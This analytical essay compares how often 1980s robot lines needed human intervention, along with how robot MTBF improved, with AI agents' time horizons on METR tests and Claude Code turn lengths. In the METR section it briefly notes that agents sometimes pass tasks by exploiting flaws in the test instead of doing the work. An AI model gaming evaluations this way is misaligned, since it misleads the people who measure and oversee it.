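Factory A's line had good robots but still stopped every 51 minutes. Sensors monitored the cooling water, shielding gas and electric current at each welding torch, and an interruption in any of them halted the robot. Failed welds made up half of the factory's incidents. Each took only about six minutes to deal with, but somebody had to go inside the fence to find out what had happened because the layout made it hard to see from outside. Robot-related problems of every kind made up only 6% of incidents.

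In some incidents, nothing had gone wrong. Whenever a different model of car came down line B5, a worker had to enter the change into the controls, which took a minute or two. A failure log would not include these interventions.

Restarting usually took little work. Staff reset equipment in 53% of incidents, adjusted or cleaned something in 26%, and replaced faulty equipment in 14%, though one incident could involve several of these. When a stiff joint halted a robot on B6 or B7, maintenance workers sometimes raised the current limit on its motor. Jones thought this quick fix contributed to the fuses that later blew on those lines.

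### Why skilled workers stayed beside the line

Half of the stops with a recorded duration lasted less than 4.6 minutes, but a few very long ones raised the mean to 16.4 minutes. Stops longer than an hour made up 3% of all incidents but 56% of the lost time.

Jones found that the durations roughly followed a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. Such a curve arises when many influences multiply together, and it has a long tail of large values. With durations in minutes, Jones's curve has a mean logarithm μ of 1.66 and a standard deviation σ of 1.209, so

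median = exp(μ) = 5.3 minutes

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2) = 10.9 minutes

The curve's median is about right, but its mean is a third too low. It implies that 2% of stops would last more than an hour, but about 4% did. The curve therefore describes typical stops well, but using it to plan for the longest ones would be too optimistic.

Since most stops were short, it may seem odd that the factories paid for constant attendance. In A and B, electricians and fitters worked permanently on the robot lines. Factory A had up to four of them and a foreman for its twelve robots, as well as four people to load and unload. Line B7 shows what they were there for. It ran for 26 minutes on average between the end of one stop and the start of the next, and each stop cost about 6 minutes, which gives an availability of 81%. Had the staff worked elsewhere and needed ten more minutes to arrive each time, availability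 would have fallen to 62%:

26 / (26 + 6 + 10) = 0.62

B7 had almost no chance of running overnight unattended. If stops came at a constant rate, it had about a 10% chance of running for an hour without one, and about one chance in a hundred million of running for eight hours. Robot failures alone occurred once every 21 line hours, so a manager who counted only those would have estimated a 68% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift.

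Management partly determined how skilled the workers who handled incidents were. In Factory A, both an electrician and a fitter attended nearly every incident, even though they had to replace faulty equipment in only 4% of them. In Factory F, shop-floor supervisors handled most incidents themselves, although some had little training on the robots. Safety rules could also add labour. Factory A eventually required a second worker to stand by an emergency stop button while the first was inside the fence. Jones often saw workers there bypass the safeguards, and he tentatively suggests that people do this when safeguards are awkward to use.

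### How the machines depended on one another

Jones calculates that robot-related problems made robots unavailable for only 0.8% of their working hours. He calls this 99.2% availability "enviable" and concludes that the trouble came from how machines interacted once a factory had built robots into a larger system.

The arithmetic supports him. Robot-related stops totalled 30,000 minutes, which is 0.8% of the robots' combined working hours but 8.6% of the lines' hours, because each line-hour included eleven robot-hours on average. The 99.2% availability figure includes time when a robot stood idle waiting for its neighbour.

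Jones explained the interactions with an idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in nuclear plants and other high-risk technologies. Perrow called a system tightly coupled if each step depends on the timing of the last and there is little slack or spare stock, so that people have hardly any time to react before a fault spreads. He considered most manufacturing loosely coupled, but Jones expected robots to make it more tightly coupled.

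He found examples on the lines with the most machinery. On B6 and B7, machines moved out of sequence and repeatedly broke off the bars that carried parts between stations. All of the roughly sixty robot collisions happened on these two lines, partly because their robots worked within each other's reach. In Factory F, a sequence fault led a robot to lift the circular track that carried the parts, and the track began to move while the robot was still welding.

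But Jones also says that tight coupling was not a major cause of interruptions, and his figures support this, since sequence faults started only 1.6% of them. His two statements are compatible if coupling mattered mostly after a stop had begun. A crooked part or a failed weld would matter little on a standalone machine, but on a coupled line it could idle all the other machines. On B5, some faults stopped all eight robots, and others stopped only four or two.

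The number of machines also mattered. Lines A, B5, B6 and B7 had an incident every 9 to 16 robot-hours, a fairly narrow range for lines of 8 to 23 robots. One would expect roughly this if each robot added a similar amount of trouble from tools, workpieces and nearby equipment. Line F was an exception, with an incident every 3 robot-hours, because most of the machinery around its two robots was special-purpose welding equipment that often broke down.

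### Do robot lines still stop this often?

Modern robots have far fewer faults than those of 1983, if makers' figures are any guide. The best-known later figures for whole robot cells suggest a much smaller change in how often production stops. (A cell is one or more robots with the equipment around them.) According to Sickler, writing in 2019, the average cell is available 88% of the time and stops every 87 minutes. He adds that 80% of stops have nothing to do with the robot, and that staff fix three-quarters of these within 12 minutes. If the 87 minutes are running time, the average stop lasts about 12 minutes:

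87 × (1/0.88 − 1) = 11.9

Jones's lines ran for an average of 50 minutes between stops and then stood still for 13. Comparing that interval with Sickler's 87 minutes gives only weak evidence that it less than doubled while makers' claimed MTBFs rose about a hundredfold. Sickler's cells may have had fewer robots than Jones's lines, which would make their longer interval less impressive. He credits the 88% and the 87 minutes to a study in the *International Journal of Performability Engineering* but gives neither its title nor its date. His breakdown of robot downtime matches one that Starr and colleagues published in the 1990s, so the 87 minutes may be old too. He also headed a company that sold monitoring, so he stood to benefit if factories believed that their cells stopped often. The figures are plausible, but they are poor evidence about factories in 2019, and especially about factories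 now.

Better-documented evidence comes from flexible manufacturing systems, groups of computer-controlled machine tools that can switch between products. Vineyard and colleagues (1999), in *Failure rate distributions for flexible manufacturing systems*, recorded every failure of one such system in the United States over five months. The owner repaired machines only after they failed, so early replacement did not hide any failures.

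The study sorted the failures into six types: mechanical, electrical, electronic, hydraulic, human and software. Each type had its own pattern of failure and repair times. Researchers simulating such systems had usually assumed a single type of failure, often with a constant rate, and the study concludes that their models were much too simple. Human failures were the hardest to identify, and people often recorded them as something else. Repairing one type of failure could also cause another, much as the higher current limits in Factory B led to blown fuses.

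Vineyard and colleagues also point out that the skilled machinists who used to run machine tools did maintenance work that the owners of automated systems had overlooked. They listened and watched for wear, made small corrections and reported trouble before it became serious. When a factory replaced them with software, recorded failures could therefore rise even if the machines were no worse, because problems that an operator once dealt with while running the machine now went unaddressed until they stopped production.

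### Counting assists separately

Makers of semiconductor equipment and their customers dealt with the problem by agreeing on definitions. SEMI first published its standard on equipment reliability, known as E10, in 1986, the year of Jones's thesis. Weidman, who had been the reliability engineer at a maker of machines that coat silicon wafers with metal, explained its main distinction in a 2009 talk. An assist is an unplanned interruption that ends when a human operator or a host computer restarts the machine, with no parts replaced except specified consumables and no lasting departure from normal operation. Every other unplanned interruption is a failure. Since each interruption is one or the other, their rates add:

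1/MTBI = 1/MTBA + 1/MTBF

where MTBI is the mean time between interrupts and MTBA the mean time between assists.

Staff replaced faulty equipment in 14% of Jones's incidents, or once every 7.5 line hours. If all the other incidents count as assists, there was an assist every 73 minutes, and the two rates together give the 63 minutes in the table. The split is approximate, because some repairs without new parts would still be failures under E10, and some incidents were planned. It suggests that a customer who asked only about failures would have expected one stop per shift but had seven or eight.

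The semiconductor equipment that Weidman described had a specified MTBF of 250 hours and a specified availability of more than 85%, but his talk gives no target for assists. A buyer could easily have received a machine that met both specifications and still needed a one-minute restart every half hour.

Under E10, a stop counts as an assist even if a computer restarts the machine without human help. Assists can therefore outnumber human interventions, and the gap widens as software clears more stops. A factory can reduce its need for people in this way without making any machine more reliable.

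### How some factories run unattended

Some factories run for days with nobody on the floor, a practice called lights-out manufacturing. The robot maker FANUC is the usual example. This seems to contradict Jones's figures. A line with a constant stop rate would need to average 455 hours between stops to have a 90% chance of running through a 48-hour weekend without one, which is over five hundred times the average on Jones's lines.

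But a factory can run unattended even if its machines sometimes stop, as long as they don't depend on one another. Suppose twenty machines each stop once every 24 hours on average and stay stopped until someone restarts them. If they work separately through a 16-hour unattended night, the factory produces 73% of its full output on average. If the same machines form a line in which any stop halts the rest, the line runs for an average of 1.2 hours and produces less than a tenth of its full output.

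Lights-out, or unattended, running suits work that can wait. A machine tool with a stack of metal blanks beside it can stop at midnight and do no harm until morning, whereas a stopped welding station on a car line holds up everything behind it. A claim that a factory ran unattended for a weekend is weak evidence of how often its machines stopped, unless it also gives the number still running on Monday.

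Better robots alone wouldn't let a coupled line run without a person. Sickler describes a service FANUC sells that orders a replacement part and sends a technician before the old part fails. This can prevent long and expensive breakdowns. On Jones's lines, however, robot failures caused only one stop in thirty, and the other twenty-nine would still have needed a person.

### Which of these figures corresponds to an AI agent's?

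Interventions are the closest match to corrections of an AI agent, so the relevant figures in Jones's records are the 63 minutes between incidents on a line and the 11.5 robot-hours per incident, not the 347 hours between robot failures. The figure per robot is closer for an agent that works alone with a few tools, although it still depends on the equipment around the robot. If many agents pass work to one another and each must wait for the one before it, the figure per line is closer.

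Making robot parts more reliable may barely lengthen the time between line stops. In the factories Jones studied, the average interval would have risen from 63 minutes to 65 if no robot part had ever failed, and to 88 if there had been no robot-related problems of any kind, including halted controllers and faulty tools. Even if robot makers had improved their MTBF a thousandfold, the line would still have needed people nearby. Growth rates in makers' MTBFs describe the reliability of parts, so they shouldn't be used to forecast how long an AI agent can work alone.

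Robot lines usually stopped when something went wrong, but an AI agent may keep going. A sensor or automatic control stopped the line in more than four-fifths of Jones's incidents, and a person stopped it in 17%. The time between interventions on a robot line therefore depends mainly on how often the work goes wrong, while for an agent it also depends on how closely someone is watching.

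## How fast did robot reliability improve, and why?

Between 1975 and 2019, the mean time between failures (MTBF) that makers quoted for their robots rose 100-fold to 250-fold, doubling about every six years. Factory records suggest a similar pace. But both rates rest on very few figures, and other pairs of figures from the same record give doubling times from three to nineteen years.

### Doubling times

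If an MTBF grows at a steady rate from M₁ to M₂, then

doubling time = years × ln 2 / ln(M₂/M₁)

Makers' early figure is 400 hours, from *Designing robots for industrial environments*, and their later claims, which Sickler listed in 2019, range from 40,000 to 100,000 hours. For users, Jones measured an early figure of 347 hours in four British factories, and *Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* (October 2015) implies later figures of 5,300 to 20,900 hours.

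One maker's claim would make the trend much steeper. ABB's *IRB 6700*, a 2013 brochure for a large robot used in car plants, gives a "minimum time between failures" of 400,000 hours, or about 46 years of continuous running. The brochure calls this number calculated, and a presentation by ABB (2013) from the same month calls it the MTBF the company designed the arm for. It is therefore a design figure, and it probably leaves out the controller.

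| Starting figure | Final figure | Years | Growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unimate, 400 hours (1975) | Lowest claim in Sickler, 40,000 (2019) | 44 | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| Unimate, 400 hours (1975) | Highest claim in Sickler, 100,000 (2019) | 44 | 250-fold | 5.5 |
| Unimate, 400 hours (1975) | ABB design figure, 400,000 (2013) | 38 | 1,000-fold | 3.8 |
| Jones, 347 hours (1986) | Worst paint-shop robot, 5,300 (2015) | 29 | 15-fold | 7.4 |
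| Jones, 347 hours (1986) | Best paint-shop robot, 20,900 (2015) | 29 | 60-fold | 4.9 |
| Jones, 347 hours (1986) | Toyota, 30,000 (2007) | 21 | 86-fold | 3.3 |
| Japanese survey, about 370 hours (1981) | Canadian survey, about 750 (2000) | 19 | 2-fold | 19 |

Small errors in these figures or their dates matter little over such long periods. If the Unimate's real MTBF was 200 hours instead of 400, the makers' figures doubled eight or nine times rather than seven or eight. Most of Jones's records come from 1983, and the paint-shop study covers seven years of maintenance data, but measuring from the middle of one period to the middle of the other shortens the users' doubling times by only a few months.

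Changes of definition could distort the comparison much more. A robot's failure rate can change by a factor of forty depending on whether the user counts the gripper, wiring and sensors as part of the robot. The paint shop's typical MTBF, around 10,000 hours, is 29 times Jones's figure, so a change of definition could account for the whole improvement. It probably doesn't, because Jones counted only broken robot parts, and the leading cause of failure in the paint shop was a motor inside the robot. But Jones's record comes mostly from welding lines, and welding is harder on robots than painting.

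A line through two points also doesn't show what happened between them. A line from the Canadian survey to Toyota's figure would show MTBFs doubling every 16 months between 2000 and 2007, while one from Toyota's figure to the paint shop's would show reliability falling. A doubling time of about six years is a fair summary of the whole record, but anything from four to ten years would be hard to rule out.

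### What made the robots better

According to a timeline by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, the first Unimates moved by hydraulic pressure and followed a program stored on a magnetic drum. Faulty drum motors made early robots in car plants crush their workpieces, and hydraulic power supplies caused 51 of the 185 robot failures that Jones counted.

*Systematic Survey on Industrial Robots* (Kodaira, 2024) traces how makers replaced hydraulic robots with electric ones. Kodaira saw much of this firsthand, having begun developing robots at Mitsubishi Electric in 1978. In 1973 the Swedish firm ASEA, now part of ABB, announced the IRB 6, an arm with electric motors and a microprocessor. Motors were then so heavy for their power that ASEA mounted three of them at the base and moved the arm through linkages. The first customer outside ASEA used its robots to polish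 steel pipe bends. A company history by ABB describes them as running virtually nonstop in a dirty plant, though this is a maker's anecdote. Other makers soon followed ASEA's design, and the federation's timeline places the change from hydraulic to electric spot-welding robots in 1979.

The electric motors then improved too. Early electric robots used direct-current motors, in which carbon brushes rub against a rotating contact and wear away. By the late 1980s makers had switched to alternating-current servo motors, which have no brushes. Kodaira describes these as more reliable and easier to maintain, though harder to control. Makers could use them only once power electronics had improved enough. A much stronger magnet, invented in 1982, made motors smaller, which let designers build arms with fewer parts.

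Position sensors changed in the same years. The older type counted pulses as the motor turned and lost the count when the power went off, so the robot had to find its starting position at every restart. The newer type reads the motor's position directly. This probably did more to ease restarts than to raise the MTBF, because having to find the starting position isn't a failure.

A reducer between the motor and the joint lowers the speed from several thousand revolutions a minute to a few dozen. Assembly Magazine notes that early robots drove their rotating joints with chains. European makers began to use the harmonic drive, a compact reducer with a flexible steel gear, in the early 1970s. A robot joint constantly speeds up, brakes and reverses, which strains the gear, so the manufacturer developed a version for robots and put it on sale in 1977. Kodaira reports that its reliability improved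 markedly during the 1980s. Two other kinds of reducer designed for robots followed in 1984 and 1985.

None of these changes alone could have produced a hundredfold improvement. Removing all 51 hydraulic faults would have raised the MTBF in Jones's factories by only 38%. Drives caused a quarter of robot downtime in the car plants that Starr and colleagues studied, so perfect motors and gears would have left three-quarters of it. For a robot's total failure rate to fall a hundredfold, every part that once caused more than 1% of failures has to improve, even the connectors and fuses, and that takes years of tracing faults one at a time.

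Larger production runs made this work possible. Kodaira notes that 84 Japanese makers offered 299 models in 1983, while the industry shipped only slightly more than 20,000 robots. That is about 70 robots per model. If each robot ran 5,000 hours a year with an MTBF of 400 hours, 70 robots would still fail about 875 times a year, which was enough to learn from for the early gains. At an MTBF of 50,000 hours, they would fail seven times a year and the maker might wait years to see the same fault twice, so the later gains required larger runs.

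Car makers held competitions to choose their suppliers, and from the mid-1980s many robot makers left the market. The survivors settled on two main designs, a six-axis arm and a simpler four-axis one, and in the 1990s they standardised the technology across their models. A gearbox fault found in one model could then lead to a fix in several. Average reliability must also have risen partly because makers of poor robots had left.

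Today's fleet is so large that makers still have many failures to study. Five million robots running 5,000 hours a year would fail 250,000 times annually even with an MTBF of 100,000 hours.

Kodaira's history gives the order of the changes but doesn't show how much each one improved reliability. He writes that by about 2000 the surviving makers' robots were mature and differed little in performance, and makers had begun to compete on how well their robots fitted into a production system. If reliability followed the same course, most of the gain from new components came before then, and the high MTBFs of the 2010s came more from refinement.

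### Burn-in, Weibull analysis and planned repairs

A customer's robots can also fail less often because someone deals with the faults at another time. For example, makers run each new robot before delivery until its weak parts have had a chance to fail, a practice called burn-in.

The 1992 American standard ANSI R15.05-3 sets out a test that includes 24 hours in which the robot moves its axes individually and 48 hours in which it moves them together. The standard was meant to replace the various tests customers had been demanding. Makers may use another method if their quality control is at least as good.

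Burn-in works better on a reliable design than on a poor one. A robot with an MTBF of 400 hours and no early faults still has a 16% chance of failing within 72 hours, so a maker in 1975 would have learned little from a single failure. With an MTBF of 50,000 hours, the chance is about one in 700, and a failure during the test almost certainly points to a defect. Burn-in gives the customer a robot that fails less in its first months, but it improves the design only if the maker also finds out why the part failed and changes how it is made.

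Toyota tried to match the remedy to the kind of fault. In the Weibull model that Sakai and Amasaka used, the hazard rate at age t is

hazard = (k/η) × (t/η)^(k−1)

Here η sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard falls with age if k is below 1, as when some parts leave the factory defective. It is constant at k = 1 and rises if k is above 1, as when parts wear out. Sakai and Amasaka used their analysis to derive a strategy of component screening, reliability design and lifetime estimation. Screening suits parts with a falling hazard, and lifetime estimates suit parts that wear out. Redesign can help in all three cases, but it is the main remedy when failures occur at random.

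The shape matters because replacing a part early helps only if the part is ageing. If a plant replaces gears with k = 3 at 40% of η, only 6% will have failed by then, and each new gear starts again with a low hazard. With k = 1, a third of the parts will have failed by the same age, and scheduled replacement wastes money because a new part is exactly as likely to fail as the old one was.

Sakai and Amasaka report that Toyota applied the method in its factories worldwide and that its robots' operating life improved. Since the method combines redesign with well-timed replacement, Toyota's MTBF of about 30,000 hours reflects both better robots and better maintenance. Another user with poorer maintenance could get a lower MTBF from the same robots.

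Condition-based maintenance mostly changes when a repair happens. According to ABB's *Data-based robot maintenance*, the conventional practice is to service every robot once a year or after 20,000 operating hours, however hard it has worked. ABB instead records the torque, acceleration and idle time of each joint and examines the most heavily used robots in a fleet more closely. Usually, fewer than 5% of robots need action. This account comes from a company that sells the service, but the logic is sound because two robots of the same age may have done very different amounts of work.

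Car makers have a strong incentive to avoid unplanned stops. ABB's *Digital robotics solutions for the automotive industry* says that a stop can cost a large car factory a million dollars an hour or more, and that many car makers accept a lot of planned downtime to prevent failures. This incentive helps explain why robot makers who advertise 100,000 hours between failures also sell software that warns of the next one, a question Sickler raises.

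Planned replacement can make a robot look far more reliable than it is. If its parts would break four times in 20,000 hours and technicians replace three of them before they fail, the recorded MTBF rises from 5,000 hours to 20,000, even though the technicians still have four repairs to do. That fourfold rise equals two of the roughly five doublings that separate Jones's factories from the paint shop.

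Monitoring sometimes prevents wear as well, by revealing that a badly written program is overloading a joint. ABB points out that unless the program is corrected, a new gearbox will fail just as the old one did. Correcting it lowers the failure rate. Design can also reduce planned maintenance. ABB claims that the IRB 6700 runs twice as long between services as before, and that repairs take up to 15% less time.

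Electric drives, better motors and reducers, and the correction of repeated faults made the robots themselves more reliable. Burn-in testing moved failures to the manufacturer's site, and scheduled replacement moved repairs into planned stops. The difference may not matter to a production manager, but an estimate of how often a robot needs human attention should include planned repairs.

### Duane's law

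Engineers have a standard model of how a machine improves as people find and remove its faults. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted failure records for several kinds of equipment, including aircraft generators, on logarithmic scales. The average MTBF so far rose in roughly a straight line with the total hours of operation. In symbols, if N(T) is the number of failures in the first T hours, then

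T / N(T) = T^a / c

where c is a constant and a is the slope of the line. If a is zero, there is no improvement. If it is 0.5, the MTBF doubles each time total operating hours quadruple.

The law makes sense if faults differ in how often they cause a failure. The common ones appear early, and engineers remove them. The rest take many more running hours to find, and removing each one lowers the failure rate less. Each doubling of the MTBF then takes far more running time than the last.

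Larry Crow, a statistician at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned this into a statistical model in the 1970s, now known as the Crow-AMSAA model. It treats failures as random events whose rate changes with total operating time:

failure rate at T = c × (1 − a) × T^(−a)

The current MTBF is the inverse of this rate and equals the average MTBF so far divided by (1 − a). It is higher than the average because the average includes failures from before the fixes.

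Crow's version also gives an estimate of a from the times at which failures happened. For n failures at times t₁ to tₙ in a test of T hours,

1 − a = n / [ln(T/t₁) + ln(T/t₂) + … + ln(T/tₙ)]

If a prototype runs for 1,000 hours and fails at 20, 80, 200, 450 and 800 hours, the natural logarithms of 1,000 divided by each failure time add up to 9.07. So 1 − a is 5/9.07, or 0.55, and a is 0.45. The MTBF is 200 hours averaged over the whole run, but about 360 hours (200/0.55) at the end of it. With only five failures, the uncertainty in a is about ±0.25, which is too large for a firm estimate.

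According to NIST's handbook, *a* usually falls between 0.3 and 0.6 in programmes to improve reliability. A programme with a value near 0.3 is barely effective, while 0.6 is close to the best that engineers have achieved.

### An estimate for industrial robots

Crow's formula requires the time of every failure, which the robot record doesn't include. But two MTBFs and the total operating hours at each date are enough for a rough estimate of a. The estimate here is an original calculation based on published numbers and several assumptions.

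The starting point is the three million hours of Unimate operation that Engelberger reported in 1974, with an MTBF of 400 hours. The end point is the total running time of the world's robots up to 2019, which nobody measures directly, so it has to come from the size of the fleet:

- *World survey reports boom in robot investment* puts total sales up to the end of 1999 at about 1.1 million robots. Sales had grown quickly, so most of these were fairly new. At six or seven years of service each, they had worked for about 7 million robot-years.
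- International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million robots at work in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. The fleet in 2018 was therefore a little under 2.5 million. If it averaged 1.3 million between 2000 and 2018, that adds about 25 million robot-years.
- The year 2019 adds nearly 3 million more.

The total is about 35 million robot-years. At 5,000 hours a year, somewhere between two-shift and three-shift working, this makes 175 billion hours, or 58,000 times Engelberger's three million. Then

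a = ln(M₂/M₁) / ln(T₂/T₁)

For a final MTBF of 40,000 hours, a is 4.61/10.97, or 0.42. For 100,000 hours, it is 5.52/10.97, or 0.50. Both values are well inside the usual range.

The choice of MTBF matters more than errors in the fleet's hours, which have little effect because the formula uses only the logarithm of the hours. The hours are uncertain because yearly hours per robot are a guess and the robot stock figures are estimates, as the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics Industrial Robots* (2025) makes clear.

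| Assumption | Estimated a |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.42–0.50 |
| Robots run 2,500 hours a year | 0.45–0.54 |
| Robots run 8,000 hours a year | 0.40–0.48 |
| Starting MTBF of 500 hours | 0.40–0.48 |
| World total of 30 million hours by 1974, not 3 million | 0.53–0.64 |
| Final MTBF of 10,000 hours, as in the paint shop (2015) | 0.30 |
| Final MTBF of 400,000 hours, ABB's design figure (2013) | 0.65 |

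Engelberger's 1974 total of three million hours covers only his own company's robots, while the later figure covers every maker's. Other firms were already selling robots by then, so the world total was higher, and starting from that higher total would make the slope steeper. ABB's figure gives a slope above the usual range, which is another reason not to treat that figure as a measured MTBF.

A bigger problem is that the smooth curve fits the first decade badly. Kodaira reports shipments of fewer than 10,000 Japanese robots in 1980 and just over 20,000 in 1983. Based on those figures, the world's robots had probably run for at least 500 million hours by the end of 1983, about 170 times Engelberger's total. With a = 0.45, the MTBF should have risen tenfold, to around 4,000 hours, but Jones measured 347. The growth from Jones's MTBF to the paint shop's then gives a slope of about 0.5 to 0.7,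 steeper than the makers' figures suggest.

Part of the explanation may be that the Unimate's 400 hours was what the design could do, and robots in factories did worse. But the number of competing makers probably matters more. Duane's law describes a single product whose engineers learn from its failures. In 1983 dozens of firms were selling new electric arms, and they could learn little about their own gears and circuit boards from a thousand hours on a hydraulic Unimate, so much of the industry had in effect started again. The slope of 0.42 to 0.50 is therefore an average over many designs and several fresh starts. A single maker that kept improving one design might have followed a different line.

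### Years or operating hours?

A plant that bought robots in 1990 and replaced them in 2002 could expect the new ones to run about four times as long between failures. That improvement looks slow compared with computers, which were doubling in power every couple of years. But when measured in operating hours instead of years, robots improved about as fast as other machines whose makers work to remove faults.

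The two descriptions fit together because doubling the MTBF takes 1/a doublings of total hours:

doubling time of MTBF = doubling time of total operating hours / a

Between 1974 and 2019, the robots' total hours doubled nearly sixteen times, or about every 2.8 years. Dividing by the slope of 0.45 gives an MTBF doubling time of 6.3 years, in line with the makers' figures. A product with the same slope whose total hours doubled every six months would double its MTBF in about 13 months, even if its engineers were no better at fixing faults, because they would see the faults sooner.

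The forecast for robots also depends on whether progress is measured against calendar years or operating hours. The Robot Report puts the fleet at 4.28 million in 2023, and with 5 million in 2025, the total since the 1960s has reached about 60 million robot-years. The fleet now adds about 8% to that total each year, so the total takes about nine years to double rather than 2.8. If a stays at 0.45, the next doubling of the MTBF will take nearly twenty years. Extending the six-year trend would give an eightfold improvement over the next eighteen years, while a forecast based on operating hours would have the MTBF roughly double.

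## How long do AI agents now work without correction?

In tests, the best AI agents of late 2026 complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week. In everyday use, a popular coding agent typically works for 45 seconds before it stops and waits for a person. The tests measure how difficult a task an agent can complete without human intervention, while the everyday figure depends mainly on what people ask for and how long they let the agent run.

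### How METR tests an agent

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) ranks tasks by length because agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a job but had trouble stringing many steps together. METR times professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the result is two hours.

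Each agent now gets six independent runs at each task, roughly a thousand runs in all, with limits on time and tokens. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work, so METR flags suspicious runs and has several people review them before it fits the curve it uses to estimate the horizon.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent. If the model has a 50% chance on each attempt at a mixed task, a second attempt raises the overall chance of at least one success from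 50% to 58%, compared with 75% for independent attempts.

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, which would probably be the most useful to someone who wants to leave an agent alone. With β = 1 in METR's curve, the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon, or about three minutes for an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours. To measure it accurately, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are hard to design and time. Faulty tasks would also matter much more, because if a mistake in the test makes two tasks in a hundred impossible, no agent can score above 98%. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend to the other two.

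### From two seconds to twelve hours

The earliest figure below comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's results. The time horizons for mid-2025 come from tdo (2025), in the LessWrong comment thread *tdko's Shortform*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from another LessWrong post, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, and the figure for its successor comes from Cotra.

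| Model | Maker | When METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Model from 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes, later revised to 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

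In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and, at the same time, the warning about measurements above 16 hours. The timing suggests that the estimate for this model was at least 16 hours.

The estimates were already uncertain before then. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about sixteen months of progress at the pace of the time. Cotra attributes this uncertainty to the small number of long tasks, many of which have only guessed human completion times, and to the best models now solving most of the suite. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. Different results on a few of those tasks would have moved the estimate by hours.

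The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. According to the LessWrong post on that release, the doubling time since 2023 then fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. The tasks and testing software had changed, but the models were the same.

Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people affect the time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results on the assumption that these figures were uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at a 131-day doubling time. Accounting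 for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the trend, because the factor cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. It would not cancel out if the error grew with task length, which ErnestScribbler suggests could happen if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. The public data are not enough to test this.

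Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a small improvement could double a model's horizon several times if it starts in that range. The best models have had horizons above an hour since o3, which means the more recent doublings should have been harder to achieve.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's response to the shortage of long tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a new suite with more open-ended work and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length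 of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These two results fit the earlier ones. Growth from 5 hours 20 minutes to a 40-hour week is 2.9 doublings. Eleven months passed between METR's entry for Opus 4.5 and the update, so the horizon doubled every 3.8 months on average. Since GPT-2's two seconds, horizons have grown 72,000-fold, or sixteen doublings in less than eight years. That is an average of one every six months, so growth since late 2025 has been clearly faster than the long-run pace.

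The models did worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI models, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of human performance at rating philosophical arguments.

METR had seen similar weaknesses in June. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably take over frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

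A likely cause is that companies train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards results and works best where a computer can check them, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR has found exponential growth in other fields as well, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The working-week figure therefore applies to well-specified software work, and the horizon for planning a research programme could be far shorter.

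### How long Claude Code runs at a time

The best public record of agents in use comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It analysed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and measured how long each turn lasted. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

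The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was just as stable, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. One turn in a thousand is longer than that, so someone who gives the agent fifty instructions a day would see such a turn about once every twenty working days.

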